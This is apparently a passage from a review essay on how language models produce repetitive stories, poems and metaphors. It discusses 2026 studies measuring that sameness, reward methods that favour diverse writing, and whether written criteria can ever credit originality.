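*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that a model's answers to the same open-ended prompt had an average similarity of 0.82, and that rewording the prompt lowered this only to 0.78. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to one prompt share a topic, which raises their similarity. Even among answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% of pairs passed the 0.8 similarity threshold. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues still found much repetition. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

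Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compare stories written by people and by language models. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, along with stories that people had posted within 15 minutes of each other, and had ten models write from the same prompts. For each story, an automated method picked which of two others had the more similar plot. On 100 test cases, the method agreed with people 82% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 86% of the time.

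For most of the larger models, the candidate from the same model as the original story won 80 to 90% of the time. When a person wrote the original, the human candidate won only 30.8% of the time, so one person's plot usually had more in common with a model's than with another person's. Models seem to write something close to the average story, which resembles many human stories but lacks their range.

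*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that different models tend to express similar content in different words, so the sameness is easy to miss when reading for style. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that the share of distinct content words that two poems by the same model have in common is about twice as high for haiku as for couplets.

Training on human feedback probably contributes to the lack of variety in models' stories. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites earlier findings that such training reduces variety compared with training by imitation alone. In Thennal and Hatzel's study, a model trained only by imitation repeated its own plots least, at 62.6%.

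### Rewarding difference

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) reward variety only in stories that pass a quality check. If q is a story's quality score and d its diversity score, the reward is q when q falls below a threshold and q + d otherwise, less a penalty for length. The diversity score is higher when the stories in a group spread evenly over genres, styles and tones and share few names. No genre earns points by itself, so a horror story, for example, raises the diversity score only if the group has too little horror.

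The method raised measures of diversity by more than 9% on average over alternative methods, reportedly without changing quality. But the quality score in the reward mainly checks whether a story follows the prompt, reaches an ending and contains no comments about itself, so many dull stories would pass.

*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel et al., 2026) trains a second model to give the text generator a short piece of advice for each prompt, without changing the generator itself. The advice earns a higher reward when the resulting texts are good, far from the generator's usual answers and different from one another. A judge model also scores the advice on five written criteria, such as whether it suggests a way of thinking about the task. This use of a rubric is unusual because it scores the advice rather than the finished text.

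The researchers generated 64 responses to each test prompt and counted those that were good, unusual and distinct from the rest. Their method produced an average of 22.8 such responses, while two methods that trained the generator directly produced 16.4 and 7.6. With the same advice model, four commercial models gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, and their quality scores rose slightly. *CreativeInstruct* (2026), which trains models on examples rather than with a reward for difference, also reports more variety with little loss of quality, and people preferred its models' stories for creativity.

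Simpler remedies have mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured distance between answers. Thennal and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their word choice more random, did little to vary their plots. Both results can hold if answers differ more in wording and detail while the underlying story stays the same.

### Whether criteria can describe originality

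In *A New Kind Of Creative Poverty*, the journalist Afra Wang (2026) writes that nearly every writer she knows recoils from words such as "tapestry" and "delve", which have become signs of AI prose. Neither word was a fault when fewer texts used it. A criterion applied to one text at a time can't detect that a word has become overused, and a word can be added to a banned list only after people have noticed the overuse.

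A more general argument is that originality can't be specified at all. People write criteria by studying works already recognised as good. An original work is good partly in a way that those works were not, so under these criteria it will earn no credit for its new merit, or even be penalised for it. A poetry rubric written in 1850 would probably have required regular metre, and Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*, published five years later, would have lost marks for its free verse.

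The argument also applies to scalar reward models, since they learn from past choices. Albalak and colleagues describe a similar "creative paradox" in training, where reinforcing a creative success makes copies of it more likely, even though copies aren't creative.

The rewards for difference are one reply to this. A criterion can reward distance from a set of other texts without specifying a direction, so it can reward a story that the criterion's author never imagined. However, a page of random words is also far from other stories, so difference alone doesn't make a story good. Albalak and colleagues accept this and multiply each text's distance by its quality, so that nonsense gets almost no reward. This is in line with Strahovnik's suggestion about originality.

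The problem then lies in the quality score, which comes from a reward model. Suppose a strange and brilliant poem has a distance of 0.9, but the reward model underrates its quality at 0.2. The product of the two scores is 0.18. A neat variation on a familiar poem, with a distance of 0.4 and a quality of 0.8, scores 0.32, so training would favour the variation. Human critics also underrate strange work and sometimes correct the mistake later. A developer could likewise collect new judgments and update the reward model, but people would then have recognised the poem's merit before any criterion described it.

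Measures of novelty also depend on which texts are used for comparison. Albalak and colleagues measure distance from a model's own usual answers, because nobody can check a text against everything ever written. By that measure, if a model usually calls time a river, calling it a thief counts as new, although that metaphor is centuries old. These rewards can usefully make a model less repetitive, but they don't show that its writing is new to readers.

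### Stories compared with pictures

Fiction has more qualities that a judge can check with evidence. To decide whether an ending explains the earlier clues, a judge has to understand the whole script, but it can point to a clue the ending leaves unexplained. A judge can't use evidence in quite the same way to settle whether a composition is balanced. Written criteria can therefore cover more of what makes a story good, including consistent characters and a coherent plot. Voice and humour, like balance, still depend on the judge's taste.

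Rubrics can also do more harm in longer works. A picture's fixed frame limits how much a generator can add to satisfy a list, while a text can keep growing, as the medical answers did. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos worry instead that training will make stories too short, and their penalty is meant to keep stories at about their original length.
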